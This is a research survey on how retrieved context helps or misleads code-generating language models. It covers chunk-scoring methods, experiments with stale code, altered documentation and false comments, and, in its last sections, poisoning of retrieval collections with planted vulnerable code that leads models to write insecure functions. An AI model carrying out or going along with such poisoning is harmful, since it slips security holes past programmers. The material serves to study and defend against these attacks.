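Huo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *RepoShapley*, argue that the value of a chunk often depends on what else is in the prompt. Scoring chunks one at a time misses this dependence. An interface, which declares what a piece of code offers, may be useless unless the prompt also includes the implementation. A plausible chunk can do harm when it appears next to one that contradicts it, for example when the prompt contains both the old and new versions of a function.

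One remedy is to start with all the chunks and remove one. Deng, Shen and colleagues (2025) did this for question answering in *Influence Guided Context Selection for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They score each text by how much the quality of the answer falls when they remove it, and they keep every text with a positive score. This leave-one-out method takes no more computation than scoring chunks singly, and it gives a positive score to an interface that helps only alongside its implementation, because removing either one loses the whole gain.

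Scoring chunks by removing them one at a time fails when they contain duplicate lines. If two chunks contain the same useful line, removing either one leaves the likelihood unchanged, because the other still supplies the line. Both score zero, so a filter that keeps only positive scores would discard the line altogether. *Shapley Context Pruning* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes this failure, and Deng and colleagues avoid it by removing duplicates first. The problem could be common in code, because overlapping chunks repeat each other's lines by design.

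### The value of a set and the Shapley value

Huo and colleagues score whole sets of chunks. They define the value of a set S as the gain in log-likelihood per token when all of its chunks are in the prompt:

v(S) = [L(Y | C, S) − L(Y | C)] / |Y|

Here |Y| is the number of tokens in the correct code. The empty set has a value of 0, and a set that makes the correct code less likely has a negative value. If the correct code has ten tokens and a chunk raises the code's log-likelihood from −20 to −17, the value of that chunk alone is 0.3.

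The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, divides the value of the full set among its members. Put the chunks in a random order and add them to the prompt one by one. Each time, note how much the value changes when chunk c joins. The Shapley value of c is the average of that change over all possible orders. For K chunks, the formula is:

φ(c) = Σ [ |S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] × [ v(S ∪ {c}) − v(S) ]

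The sum runs over every set S that does not contain c, and |S| is the number of chunks in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the chunks in S come before c. The Shapley values of all the chunks add up to the value of the full set.

With two chunks, A and B, there are only two orders, and the formula becomes:

φ(A) = ½ v(A) + ½ [v(A and B) − v(B)]

An interface A and its implementation B may help only when both are in the context. If the correct code has ten tokens and a log-likelihood of −20 with neither chunk, −20 with either one alone and −16 with both, then the gains per token are v(A) = 0, v(B) = 0 and v(A and B) = 0.4.

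- φ(A) = ½ × 0 + ½ × (0.4 − 0) = 0.2
- φ(B) = ½ × 0 + ½ × (0.4 − 0) = 0.2

Each chunk has a contribution score of 0%, so a filter that keeps only chunks with positive scores would drop both and lose the entire gain. Their Shapley values, however, are both positive.

Let A be the current definition of `format_price` and B the old one. A alone raises the log-likelihood from −20 to −15. B alone raises it to −17, because it still gives the right function name and first argument. With both in the prompt, the model has no basis for choosing between them, and the log-likelihood is −19. The values are v(A) = 0.5, v(B) = 0.3 and v(A and B) = 0.1.

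- φ(A) = ½ × 0.5 + ½ × (0.1 − 0.3) = 0.15
- φ(B) = ½ × 0.3 + ½ × (0.1 − 0.5) = −0.05

The contribution scores are +25% and +15%. Because both are positive, a single-chunk filter would keep both definitions, which would give −19, while the current definition alone would give −15. The Shapley values separate the two definitions correctly.

They do not always do so. The table adds two more invented pairs and compares the Shapley values with leave-one-out scores.

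| Pair | v(A) | v(B) | v(A and B) | Leave-one-out, A and B | Shapley, A and B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface and implementation | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.2 | Both |
| Current and old definition | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2, −0.4 | 0.15, −0.05 | A only |
| Exact duplicates | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 | Either one |
| Evenly matched rivals | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.4, −0.4 | −0.05, −0.05 | Either one |

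In the last row, each chunk helps by itself, but the two together do harm. Both Shapley values are negative, so a filter that kept only chunks with positive values would keep neither. The Shapley value is an average over many possible prompts, so the chunks with positive values are not necessarily the best set. To find the best set for certain, researchers would have to compare the values of the sets themselves.

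### The cost of measuring sets

Measuring all 1,024 subsets of the ten chunks for each of RepoEval's 1,600 function calls would take about 1.6 million passes through the model, compared with 17,600 for single chunks. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) likewise describes computing exact Shapley values for retrieved documents as feasible only with few documents.

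The usual shortcut is to sample some of the orders at random. Chen and colleagues sample 50 orders for lists of about ten sentences and estimate the value of each set with a small network instead of the language model. They also prove a limit on the sampling error. For ten chunks and 50 orders, it guarantees with 95% confidence only that each estimate is off by no more than about half of the full range of possible values. Reducing that to 5% of the range would take around 4,800 orders, or about 48,000 evaluations, while measuring every set directly would take only 1,024. The actual errors are probably much smaller than the limit, and Chen and colleagues recommend sampling more than 50 orders.

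Huo and colleagues estimate the values of sets from the scores of single chunks, using a simple formula in place of the model.

### How much interactions matter in practice

Invented pairs show that interactions could mislead a single-chunk filter, but not how often they do. The evidence is mixed.

Huo and colleagues compared the two kinds of label by assuming a filter that follows them perfectly. Average edit similarity was 71.52 with every retrieved chunk in the prompt, 85.23 with chunks chosen by single-chunk labels, and 95.68 with chunks chosen by their own labels. They attribute the ten-point gap between the two kinds of label to interactions between chunks. But their labelling procedure also tests a shortlist of sets and keeps the one whose output is closest to the correct code. Picking the best of several attempts raises the score whether or not the chunks interact, so the gap may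 overstate what interactions contribute.

Li and colleagues' removal test suggests a smaller effect. If many useful chunks had looked neutral because they help only in combination with others, removing all the neutral chunks should have lowered accuracy noticeably, but accuracy fell by at most half a point. Gains elsewhere may have hidden some losses, and the correct answers were single function calls, which may need less combined information than whole functions. Still, on these tasks the single-chunk labels identified most of the chunks that mattered. Running both kinds of label through the same test, with the same model and no trial outputs, would settle the question better than either result.

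### What the labels leave out

All these scores require the correct answer. It is available in research and when preparing training data, but a tool that completes unfinished code has to predict the labels from the prompt alone. *Pointwise Mutual Information as a Performance Gauge for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) reports a likelihood measure for question answering that doesn't require the answer. It is the pointwise mutual information between the retrieved text and the question, and it correlates with the accuracy of the answers. The closest equivalent in code completion would be the pointwise mutual information between a chunk and the code before the gap. It would probably work less well, because that code is often a poor guide to what comes next.

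Likelihood also differs from correctness. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) cites earlier findings that code is less likely to work when the model is more uncertain about it, and that defective code is less predictable than correct code. These are tendencies across many samples, and a single chunk can go against them in two ways.

First, the score, like exact match, depends on a single reference version of the code, so a chunk that leads the model to write a different working version may get a negative label.

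The second comes from adding up the tokens. Suppose the correct answer has four tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.6. Each is the most probable choice, so the model writes the correct answer. Adding a chunk lowers the first token to 0.4, behind a wrong token at 0.5, and raises the other three to 0.9. The log-likelihood improves from −2.04 to −1.23, a contribution score of +40%. But the model now starts with the wrong token, so a chunk labeled positive has broken a correct completion. The calculation misses this because it scores each token given the correct tokens before it, even where the model would have written a wrong one.

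Likelihood may still be the better signal for training a filter. Huo and colleagues also tried measuring the value of a set by exact match and edit similarity, and the resulting filters did worse. They explain that a chunk can make the right answer more likely without changing the model's output, and exact match doesn't measure that improvement.

Li and colleagues chose the thresholds by trying several pairs on validation data and keeping the pair that gave StarCoder-3B the best completions. The share of chunks in each category depends on these thresholds. With a cut-off at zero, every chunk that lowers the likelihood at all would count as negative, and the negative share would be higher than 5.6%.

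Finally, each label describes a chunk's effect on one model, and the DS-1000 results suggest that the same text can harm one model and help another. Researchers can measure the labels for another model only if they can see the probabilities it gives to a chosen piece of code, which rules out services that return only finished text. Li and colleagues also measured only Python. To test whether labels made with a small open model work for a larger one, researchers could use them to filter the larger model's prompts and then check the code it writes.

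## Controlled experiments with planted misleading text

A negative contribution score shows that a chunk makes the correct code less likely, but not why. The chunk might be out of date, describe a similar function, or separate two pieces of code that belong together. To find out which flaws cause errors, researchers put a known flaw into the prompt and keep everything else the same.

This method supports causal claims that benchmark averages cannot. In a benchmark, the retriever picks different text for every task, and the tasks that attract harmful text may also be harder. Li and colleagues' tasks with negative chunks, for instance, were hard even without retrieved text. Planting the same kind of flaw in every task removes this link between harmful text and difficulty. Researchers also know in advance which mistake the flaw should produce. If the prompt contains the old definition of `format_price`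 and the model writes `format_price(total)`, it is fairly clear that the mistake came from that definition, whereas a lower average could have many causes.

Removing text from a prompt is a less reliable test than adding flawed text. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) shortened long prompts either by cutting text regardless of its content or by cutting only text that the task did not need. On every benchmark, the two methods led to different conclusions, sometimes opposite ones, about whether a shorter prompt helps. Indiscriminate cuts remove both distractions and needed information, so either loss could change the score.

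Experiments with planted flaws show that a flaw can cause errors, but not how often a real retriever returns text with that flaw.

### Outdated code

Weng and colleagues planted old versions of functions. From 31 candidates in the projects click, flask, httpx, requests and rich, they selected 17 changes to a helper function's signature (its name and arguments). For each change, they used the version before it as the stale code and the version after it as the current code.

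In each task, the model had to complete a short wrapper function by calling the helper. Simplified, the task from click looked like this:

```python
# helper before the change
def _nullpager(stream, generator, color): ...

# helper after the change
def _nullpager(stream, color): ...

# function to complete
def invoke_target(stream, color, generator):
```

In five conditions, the model received the old helper, the current one, neither, or both in either order. The prompt did not identify which version was current. Weng and colleagues discarded the results of their first run because the snippet labels contained hints about which version was old, then repeated the whole experiment with neutral labels such as `ctx-sig-001-a`.

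They then compared each output with patterns for the current call and the old call. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 17, for the three conditions without a mixture.

| Model | Retrieved code | Current call | Outdated call | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Current | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Old | 0 | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | None | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | Current | 15 | 0 | 2 |
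| gpt-4.1-mini | Old | 1 | 13 | 3 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | None | 1 | 0 | 16 |

Without retrieval, the models failed by writing calls that matched neither version. With the old code, most of their answers matched the old version, which shows that the code misled them rather than merely failing to help. Qwen wrote an outdated call on 15 tasks with the old code and on none with the current code. By McNemar's test, the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance is 0.006%, and for gpt-4.1-mini's result it is 0.02%.

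The two models also failed on mostly the same tasks. At least one of them wrote an outdated call on 16 tasks, and both did on 12 of those. Of the 28 outdated outputs, 22 left out a new argument and five kept an argument that the current helper no longer accepts. In the other one, Qwen wrote its own copy of the old helper and called that.

But the old code hardly changed the number of correct answers. Qwen went from one correct answer without retrieval to none with the old code, and gpt-4.1-mini stayed at one. The old code mostly replaced one kind of failure with another, and the experiment's design made this almost inevitable. In the `_nullpager` prompt, the helper's name appears only in the retrieved code, so a model without that code would have to guess the name and would be unlikely to write either the current call or the outdated one.

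Stale code can break a correct completion only on a task that the model can already solve. The experiment had only one such task, a call to `Session.get` in the requests library, which is so common that both models had probably memorised it. With the old version in the prompt, gpt-4.1-mini did not write an outdated call but Qwen did, which is the experiment's only clear case of retrieved code turning a right answer into a wrong one.

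When the prompt contained both versions, outdated calls fell to 4 of 17 for Qwen (23.5%) and 5 of 17 for gpt-4.1-mini (29.4%), whichever snippet came first. For gpt-4.1-mini the same five tasks failed in both orders, but for Qwen only two of the four did, so order may have mattered on individual tasks. In the discarded run, where the labels gave hints, gpt-4.1-mini's rate of outdated calls differed by 17.6 percentage points between the two orders.

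Both snippets defined a function with the same name and nothing marked one as newer, so it is unclear how the models picked the current version so often. They may have used the wrapper's arguments as a clue, though Weng and colleagues did not test this. In the `_nullpager` task, the wrapper's three arguments fit the old helper, and Qwen called the old helper in both snippet orders. Where a helper had gained an argument, a wrapper that listed the new argument would have pointed to the current version instead.

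The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 17 tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of outdated calls runs from 66% to 97% for Qwen and from 53% to 90% for gpt-4.1-mini. Weng and colleagues screened the tasks with Qwen and dropped two that it failed with the current code. Qwen's rate was 88% on the remaining 17 tasks and 79% on all 19. They checked calls by matching patterns instead of running tests, which may have miscounted some valid calls. Every old version was only one change behind the current one, so the results don't cover functions that developers had renamed, moved or rewritten without changing the signature.

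The prompt limits the conclusion more than the sample does, because the models were told to use the retrieved code as evidence about the project and to call the helper shown there. A programmer who followed those instructions and saw only the old definition would have made the same mistake. Weng and colleagues therefore treat the result as an upper bound, not an estimate of how often stale code causes errors in real tools. The problem does occur in practice. *Codified Context* (2026), a report on using coding agents in a complex codebase, describes at least two occasions when outdated project documents led agents to write code that conflicted with recent changes.

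### Altered documentation

The planted code in Weng and colleagues' experiment was entirely out of date, but documentation is often only partly wrong. *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of such partly wrong documentation. It used four Python libraries that models were unlikely to know well: Polars, Ibis and GeoPandas, which are for working with data, and Ivy, which gives several machine-learning libraries a common interface. The experiment covered 1,017 functions, or APIs, from these libraries, with one task for each.

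In each task, the model was given a few lines of code and the expected output, and had to supply the missing call. For `ivy.add`, the code defined the arrays [1, 2, 3] and [4, 5, 6], and the expected output was [5, 7, 9]. A call passed if running it produced the expected output.

Unaltered documentation helped a great deal. With the five documents BM25 ranked highest, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved about 457 tasks that it had failed without documents, and failed about 42 that it had solved without them. When the right document was among the five and a model still failed, it had usually picked the wrong function. For example, one task needed the Polars function `starts_with`, but the search also returned the page for `ends_with`, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B called that function instead. Given only the right page, it solved the task.

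Chen and colleagues then altered the documents in seven ways:

- They deleted the description, the parameter list or the example code (three separate alterations).
- They added the prefix `func_` to the function's name, or replaced the name with a synonym.
- They added a parameter that does not exist, or renamed the real ones.

They made the two name changes separately in the text and in the example code, so there are nine results for each model. The table gives the change in pass rate relative to the unaltered documents, averaged over the four libraries. For example, a drop in pass rate from 70% to 63% is a change of −10%.

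| Alteration | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example deleted | −58% | −68% | −75% | −67% |
| Parameter list deleted | +3% | 0% | +1% | 0% |
| Description deleted | 0% | +3% | −10% | −7% |
| Prefix on name, in text | −3% | −3% | −8% | −3% |
| Prefix on name, in example | −5% | −37% | −13% | −37% |
| Synonym for name, in text | −11% | −14% | −12% | −7% |
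| Synonym for name, in example | −5% | −3% | −8% | −13% |
| False parameter added | −2% | −6% | −2% | −4% |
| Parameters renamed | −13% | −14% | −10% | −5% |

Deleting the example lowered the pass rate far more than any other change, but it removes information instead of misleading the model. Much of the drop also came from the search. Without examples to match, none of the three search methods tested put the right document in the top five results for more than 33% of tasks. When Qwen2.5-Coder-32B received the right document directly, deleting the example lowered its pass rate less, from 79–90% to 56–84% depending on the library.

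False information usually did less harm, probably because the truth was still in the same document. The false parameter lowered accuracy by only 2–6%, since the example showed a call that worked without it. Renaming the parameters lowered it by 5–14%. Python calls often work without naming their arguments, but they fail if they use names that don't exist.

Adding the `func_` prefix had a much larger effect in the code example than in the text. A model that copied `ivy.func_add(x, y)` from the example called a function that does not exist, and two of the four models lost 37% of their pass rate this way. But GPT-4o mini lost only 3% when the example used a synonym, which also names a missing function. Chen and colleagues suggest that when two names in a document are very different, models may use the rest of the document to choose between them. `func_add` looks like a longer form of `add`,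 so the conflict is less obvious.

These results depend on an unusual feature of the test. Chen and colleagues made each task from an example in the function's own documentation and left that example in the documents, so the model could find the missing line and copy it. They did this to measure the most that documentation could help, but it exaggerates the value of examples and may have protected the models from false information in the rest of the document.

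One test avoided the problem. For 133 Ivy functions with more than one example, the document contained a different example from the one behind the task. The table gives the number of tasks solved when the model received only the right document. (The counts follow from the published pass rates.)

| Model | No document | Full document | Example deleted | Example only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 74 | 111 | 112 | 103 |
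| GPT-4o mini | 58 | 105 | 110 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 54 | 92 | 106 | 82 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 59 | 88 | 104 | 83 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 77 | 113 | 111 | 99 |

Here, deleting the example improved the results of four of the five models, and the two weakest gained the most. The fifth, which reasons at length before answering, did slightly better with the example. The failed outputs often copied details that did not suit the task. For the function `ivy.conv1d_transpose`, the document's only example used the setting `'VALID'`, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B used it too, although the task needed `'SAME'`. The model gave the right answer when Chen and colleagues added four more examples, two with each setting.

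The example that misled these models was correct, up to date and about the right function. It helped Qwen2.5-Coder-7B when it was the only text provided: the model solved 83 tasks with the example alone and 59 with no document. But when the prompt already included the description and parameter list, adding the example led the model to solve 16 fewer tasks. A filter that scored the example by itself would have kept it, even though this model did better without it when the rest of the document was in the prompt.

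### Misleading comments

Retrieved code usually includes comments, and comments can be wrong even when the code is right. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how wrong comments affect a model's understanding of code. In the main test, the model reads a short Python program and predicts its output for a given input. None of the tasks involve writing code. Of the 1,279 programs, 800 come from CRUXEval and 479 from LiveCodeBench.

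They inserted three kinds of misleading text, none of which changes the value that a program returns:

- comments that misdescribe the code, for example by claiming that a loop has no effect;
- print statements with similar messages;
- a false hint about the result, such as "The return value is 3" in a program that returns 4.

Seventeen models answered without writing out any reasoning. Across both collections, the comments lowered average accuracy by 13.5 percentage points, the print statements by 13.3 and the hints by 11.1. Some models lost far more. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, fell from 66.0% on the unaltered LiveCodeBench programs to 31.7% with misleading comments.

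Lam and colleagues also increased the number of misleading comments step by step, and the accuracy of the models in that test fell as the number rose, with small irregularities. This strengthens the case that the comments themselves caused the errors.

They also tried two remedies on LiveCodeBench: having the model trace the program step by step before answering, and telling it to ignore comments. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

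| Model and method | Unaltered | False comments | False comments, told to ignore | False hint | False hint, told to ignore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, direct | 67.8 | 39.7 | 41.8 | 47.7 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3, step by step | 92.1 | 70.1 | 82.0 | 90.0 | 94.6 |
| GPT-4o, direct | 64.5 | 45.7 | 45.9 | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 94.4 | 87.5 | 89.4 | 94.8 | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, direct | 54.9 | 47.9 | 48.0 | 32.6 | 32.5 |
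| Qwen2.5-72B, step by step | 90.4 | 85.4 | 86.0 | 82.7 | 84.3 |

Telling models to ignore comments made almost no difference when they answered directly. Having them trace the program helped much more, although DeepSeek-V3 still lost 22 points to false comments, or 10 when it was also told to ignore them. A correct trace does not guarantee a correct answer. On one program, Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked out the right result, 4, in its written steps and then answered 3, as the false hint had suggested.

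False hints affected some models trained to reason at length much more than others. On the LiveCodeBench programs, a false hint lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by less than one point, but its average reasoning grew from 906 tokens to 2,597. OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting fell from 100% to 71.6%. QwQ-32B lost one point overall, but it produced extremely long reasoning on four programs. On one of them, it computed the correct result several times, repeatedly rechecked it against the hint, and then wrote "Hmm" thousands of times.

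In a second test, the model had to find an input that would produce a given output. Misleading comments raised average accuracy on this test by 4% in relative terms when models answered directly. Many inputs can produce the same output, and comments claiming that the code did nothing led models to try simple inputs that happened to work. False hints still lowered accuracy by 20%.

CodeCrash is indirect evidence about retrieval because its false comments were inside the program the model had to read, and a model that misreads a program may still be able to write a correct one. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) provides some evidence about code generation. It found that altered comments, especially randomly inserted ones, can make generated code less likely to work, and that some models are much more sensitive to these changes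 than others.

### Irrelevant code in long prompts

False comments conflict with the code around them. Two studies from 2026 instead added code that was irrelevant but did not conflict, and found that it did little harm. These studies also tested how well models understand code, not how well they write it.

*SWE-QA* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) contains 9,072 multiple-choice questions about 12 Python repositories, which the researchers wrote with the help of a language model. To answer each question, a model has to connect two or three separate chunks of code, such as a function's definition and a call to it. The first run included only the necessary chunks in the prompt, and the second added unneeded chunks that a retriever had ranked highly for the question.

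| Model | Necessary chunks only | With irrelevant chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.4% | 74.3% |
| gemma-3-4b | 72.0% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.1% | 68.8% |

The losses range from 0.1 to 1.4 points. These chunks resembled the question closely enough for a retriever to choose them, so resemblance alone does not seem to lower accuracy much. However, the correct chunks were always present, and the right answer was always among the options. Elkoussy and Perez also ran this comparison only on their best-performing models, which may resist distraction better than weaker ones.

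Maharaj, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models*, used much longer prompts, with 32,000 to 128,000 tokens of Java or COBOL code. They planted an irrelevant snippet at the start, middle or end and asked questions about the rest. On the 114 Java questions in multiple-choice form, Llama-3.1-405B scored 86.8% at 32,000 tokens wherever the snippet was, and 76.3% to 78.1% at 128,000 tokens, depending on its position.

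The differences were larger when models answered without options. At 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-405B's Java score was 54.4% with the snippet at the start and 49.1% with it at the end. The smaller Granite-4-8B scored 47.4% and 39.5%. These gaps amount to six and nine questions, respectively.

The paper's abstract describes "brittle behavior in the presence of irrelevant cues", which is a stronger claim than its results support. Maharaj and colleagues did not report the same test without the irrelevant snippet, so the snippet's effect on accuracy is unknown. The nearest comparison is their ordinary Java test, where Llama-3.1-405B scored 81.6% at 32,000 tokens and 76.3% at 128,000. Its multiple-choice scores with the irrelevant snippet were no lower than these.

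The position of the needed snippet could matter far more. With 64,000 tokens of COBOL and no answer options, Granite-4-8B scored 15.6% when that snippet came first and 62.2% when it came last. In prompts this long, models may lose more accuracy by failing to use the needed snippet than by using a wrong one.

*Reasoning Shift* (2026) tested code generation with and without long irrelevant text in the prompt. On 1,055 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, the added text lowered Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy from 87% to 85% and gpt-oss-120b's from 89% to 88%. Average reasoning length also fell, from 22,837 tokens to 17,429 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 10,666 to 7,173 for gpt-oss-120b.

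In Gu and colleagues' experiments, similar code lowered scores by up to 17 points, but it was unclear whether this was because of its content or because it made the prompt longer. Length alone is a less likely explanation, because long irrelevant text lowered the scores of the two models in *Reasoning Shift* by only one or two points. The comparison is loose, since those two models are newer and stronger and the tasks are different.

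### Features that predict harm

In these experiments, the amount of planted text mattered less than whether a model could mistake it for the answer. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) shows this in a simple non-programming task, where the model had to find a particular numeric code in a prompt with many distracting entries. Accuracy stayed at 100% when the distracting entries had the same format but a different label, such as "backup code". When one of fifty distracting entries was easy to confuse with the correct one, accuracy fell to 67%. With two such entries it fell to 33%, and with all fifty the model failed all 15 trials.

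CodeCrash provides similar evidence. In addition to misleading comments, Lam and colleagues inserted code that never runs, such as branches whose condition is always false. This lowered average accuracy by 6.5 points, about half as much as the misleading comments did. The extra code made the programs harder to read but, unlike the comments, did not include false descriptions of what they do.

Harm also depends on whether the model has the correct information from another source. In the stale-code experiment, the current definition provided it and prevented most of the outdated calls. The model's memory can also provide it. Chen and colleagues repeated their alterations on 139 functions from Pandas, a very popular library. Putting the false prefix in the example lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 1% on these functions, compared with 37% on the less common libraries. But memory can be out of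 date, as in *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026), which studied functions that had changed since the models learned them. Documentation of the new version helped, but the models still sometimes wrote the old call from memory.

Correct information in the prompt does not always prevent errors. In CodeCrash, false comments misled models even though the prompt contained the whole program. Correct information may help less when it takes more work to use. A model can copy a current signature directly, but it has to trace a program to predict its output, and a false hint gives it an answer without that work. This would explain why step-by-step tracing removed so much of the damage from false hints.

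Planted text seems to do less harm when the task identifies the right answer. In pilot experiments, Weng and colleagues named the intended function or library version in the task. Strong models then followed the task and ignored retrieved snippets that conflicted with it, so later prompts left the name out. The multiple-choice options in SWE-QA may have had a similar effect. This is the least certain of the findings, because the pilots used different tasks from the main experiment. Rerunning the 17 stale-code tasks with the current arguments named in the instructions would be a better test.

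An out-of-date search index can create all these conditions at once. The old definition looks almost the same as the current one, the index may not contain the current one, and the programmer's unfinished line does not yet name the new argument.

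## Experiments with insecure and faulty retrieved code

Retrieved code with a security hole may do harm that programmers don't notice and ordinary benchmarks don't detect, because a program with such a hole can work normally for years, whereas a call to an outdated function often crashes the first time somebody runs it. Retrieved code can also contain a small bug and still look almost identical to a correct version. Both kinds of faulty code are on topic, so a retriever is more likely to return them.

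### Vulnerable examples in the collection

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, added code with known security holes to a retrieval collection. They started from 12,053 functions in C, C++, Java and Python, each with a vulnerable version, a version repaired by developers and a description of its purpose. The repaired versions made up the clean collection. For each description, the system retrieved one example and a model wrote the function.

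The main test simulated an attacker who knows what programmers will ask for, by adding the vulnerable functions that best matched each task. The table gives the results with Jina, an embedding retriever. Similarity measures how closely the output matches the repaired function, from 0 to 1.

| Model | Vulnerable output, clean collection | One vulnerable example per task | Nine per task | Similarity, clean → one example |
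|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 42% | 47% | 0.75 → 0.75 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18% | 34% | 37% | 0.60 → 0.59 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 29% | 48% | 53% | 0.77 → 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B | 25% | 44% | 49–50% | 0.76 → 0.77 |

According to the paper's abstract, a single poisoned example can compromise up to 48% of the generated code. That figure is the total share of CodeLlama's output that was vulnerable. The share was already 29% with the clean collection, so poisoning added 19 percentage points. The attack also used one matched example for each task, rather than one for the whole collection. An attacker who didn't know the tasks would need far more examples. Adding about 2,400 vulnerable functions that resembled common kinds of code raised CodeLlama's rate only from 29% to 36%.

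Still, vulnerable examples had a strong effect when they reached the prompt. Jina returned the matched example for 38% of tasks, so CodeLlama wrote roughly one extra vulnerable function for every two prompts that contained a vulnerable example.

Another language model, DeepSeek-V2.5, classified the outputs as vulnerable or not. It first summarised how each known vulnerability arose and how developers had fixed it, then checked the new code against that summary. Two of the researchers reviewed 360 outputs by hand and found that the judge's accuracy ranged from 72% for C++ to 84% for Python. If the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on code generated with and without vulnerable examples, the true increase in vulnerable outputs is probably larger than the measured one.

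The results with BM25 are harder to trust. With nine vulnerable examples per task in the collection, BM25 put one in only 7% of prompts, but Llama-3-8B's rate of vulnerable output rose by 11 points. The vulnerable examples can't directly explain all of that rise, so some of it must have another cause, such as errors by the judge. The increases with Jina are larger and don't have this problem.

### Why accuracy and likelihood miss the harm

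The similarity scores barely changed, probably because a vulnerable function and its repaired version are often almost the same text. *CoQuIR* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of code retrieval, gives the example of two versions of a short Python function that creates a pair of encryption keys. They differ only in the default key length, which is 2,048 bits in the secure version and 1,024 in the insecure one. Their edit similarity is about 0.97, and both would pass a test that checks whether the function returns two keys.

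A contribution score could favour the insecure version. Suppose the secure function has a log-likelihood of −20 without retrieval, of which −1 comes from the number 2048. With the insecure version in the prompt, the model can copy nearly everything else, so the log-likelihood of the other tokens rises from −19 to −6. The probability of 2048 falls from 37% to 2%, so its log-likelihood falls from −1 to −4. The total rises to −10, which gives a contribution score of +50%. The thresholds that Li and colleagues used would clearly label this chunk positive, although it makes the model much more likely to write the insecure number.

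A filter trained on such labels would learn to keep the chunk. These numbers are invented, and none of the security studies here computed contribution scores. Exact match would count the insecure output as wrong, but it would also count an output with a harmlessly renamed variable as wrong.

Unit tests also miss insecure code. Abazar, De Carli and Tan (2026), in *Improving Secure Code Generation with Category-Aware Agentic Retrieval*, ran Qwen2.5-Coder-7B without retrieval on 103 tasks that have both unit tests and security checks. The model's code passed the unit tests on 101 tasks but was both correct and secure on only 64. A filter trained to maximise the pass rate would treat the other 37 as successes.

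The reference code may itself be insecure, since most benchmarks and training sets take it from ordinary repositories. *Give LLMs a Security Course* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined the Java code in CodeSearchNet, a widely used collection. Of 841 pieces of code that called random-number functions, 684 (81.3%) relied on weak randomness. Not all 684 are real vulnerabilities, because weak randomness is dangerous in a password generator but harmless in a dice game. If the reference does contain a vulnerability, likelihood, exact match and edit similarity all reward the model for reproducing it.

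Retrievers also have trouble telling secure code from vulnerable code. Geng and colleagues gave 23 retrievers descriptions of 1,267 functions, each with a secure and a vulnerable version in the collection. Twenty-two of them ranked the secure version higher between 44% and 58% of the time, and the other did so 24% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. On a second set of real security fixes, the best retriever ranked the secure version higher 70% of the time. Retrievers that were good at finding relevant code were not reliably better at choosing the secure version.

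### Examples planted for particular tasks

The vulnerable functions in the first experiment came from existing projects, so they did not always suit the task. In *CodePoisonRAG*, Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026) tested a more deliberate attack, in which each planted example suited one expected task and contained one chosen weakness. They added 85 such examples, in Java and C, to a collection of 12,053 clean ones, so the planted code made up 0.7% of the total.

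The retriever placed all 85 planted examples among the top three results for their tasks. Code Llama 13B then wrote code with the chosen weakness in 79 of 85 cases. When the researchers replaced each planted example with its clean counterpart, the same weakness still appeared in 25 cases. The difference of 54 cases is the best estimate of the planted code's effect, and it is much larger than in the earlier study. Rewording the requests hardly helped, as the attack still succeeded in 78 cases.

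The planted code also reached the prompt 8 times in 50 programming tasks that the attack had not targeted, and 6 of the 8 resulting outputs were vulnerable. These tasks were not run without the planted code, so some of those 6 outputs might have been vulnerable anyway.

The exact rates depend heavily on which language model judges the code. Gadey and colleagues used GLM-5.1 as the judge, and it flagged the chosen weakness in 80% of the outputs from a second generator, Qwen 3.5 9B. A smaller judge, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, flagged it in all of them.

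This kind of planted code may be easier to notice than an unrepaired function. On average, Qwen's outputs scored 0.594 for similarity to the planted examples but only 0.169 for similarity to the underlying clean code. Comparing the outputs with the clean code might therefore have revealed the problem, but a tool that completes unfinished code has no clean version to compare against.

### Defences and their costs

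*Give LLMs a Security Course*, by Lin and colleagues, describes CodeGuarder, a defence that adds security advice to the prompt and leaves the retrieved code in place. CodeGuarder splits a request into smaller steps, looks up past vulnerabilities in code that did similar things, and keeps the advice for the riskiest steps. The advice explains what caused each vulnerability and how to fix it.

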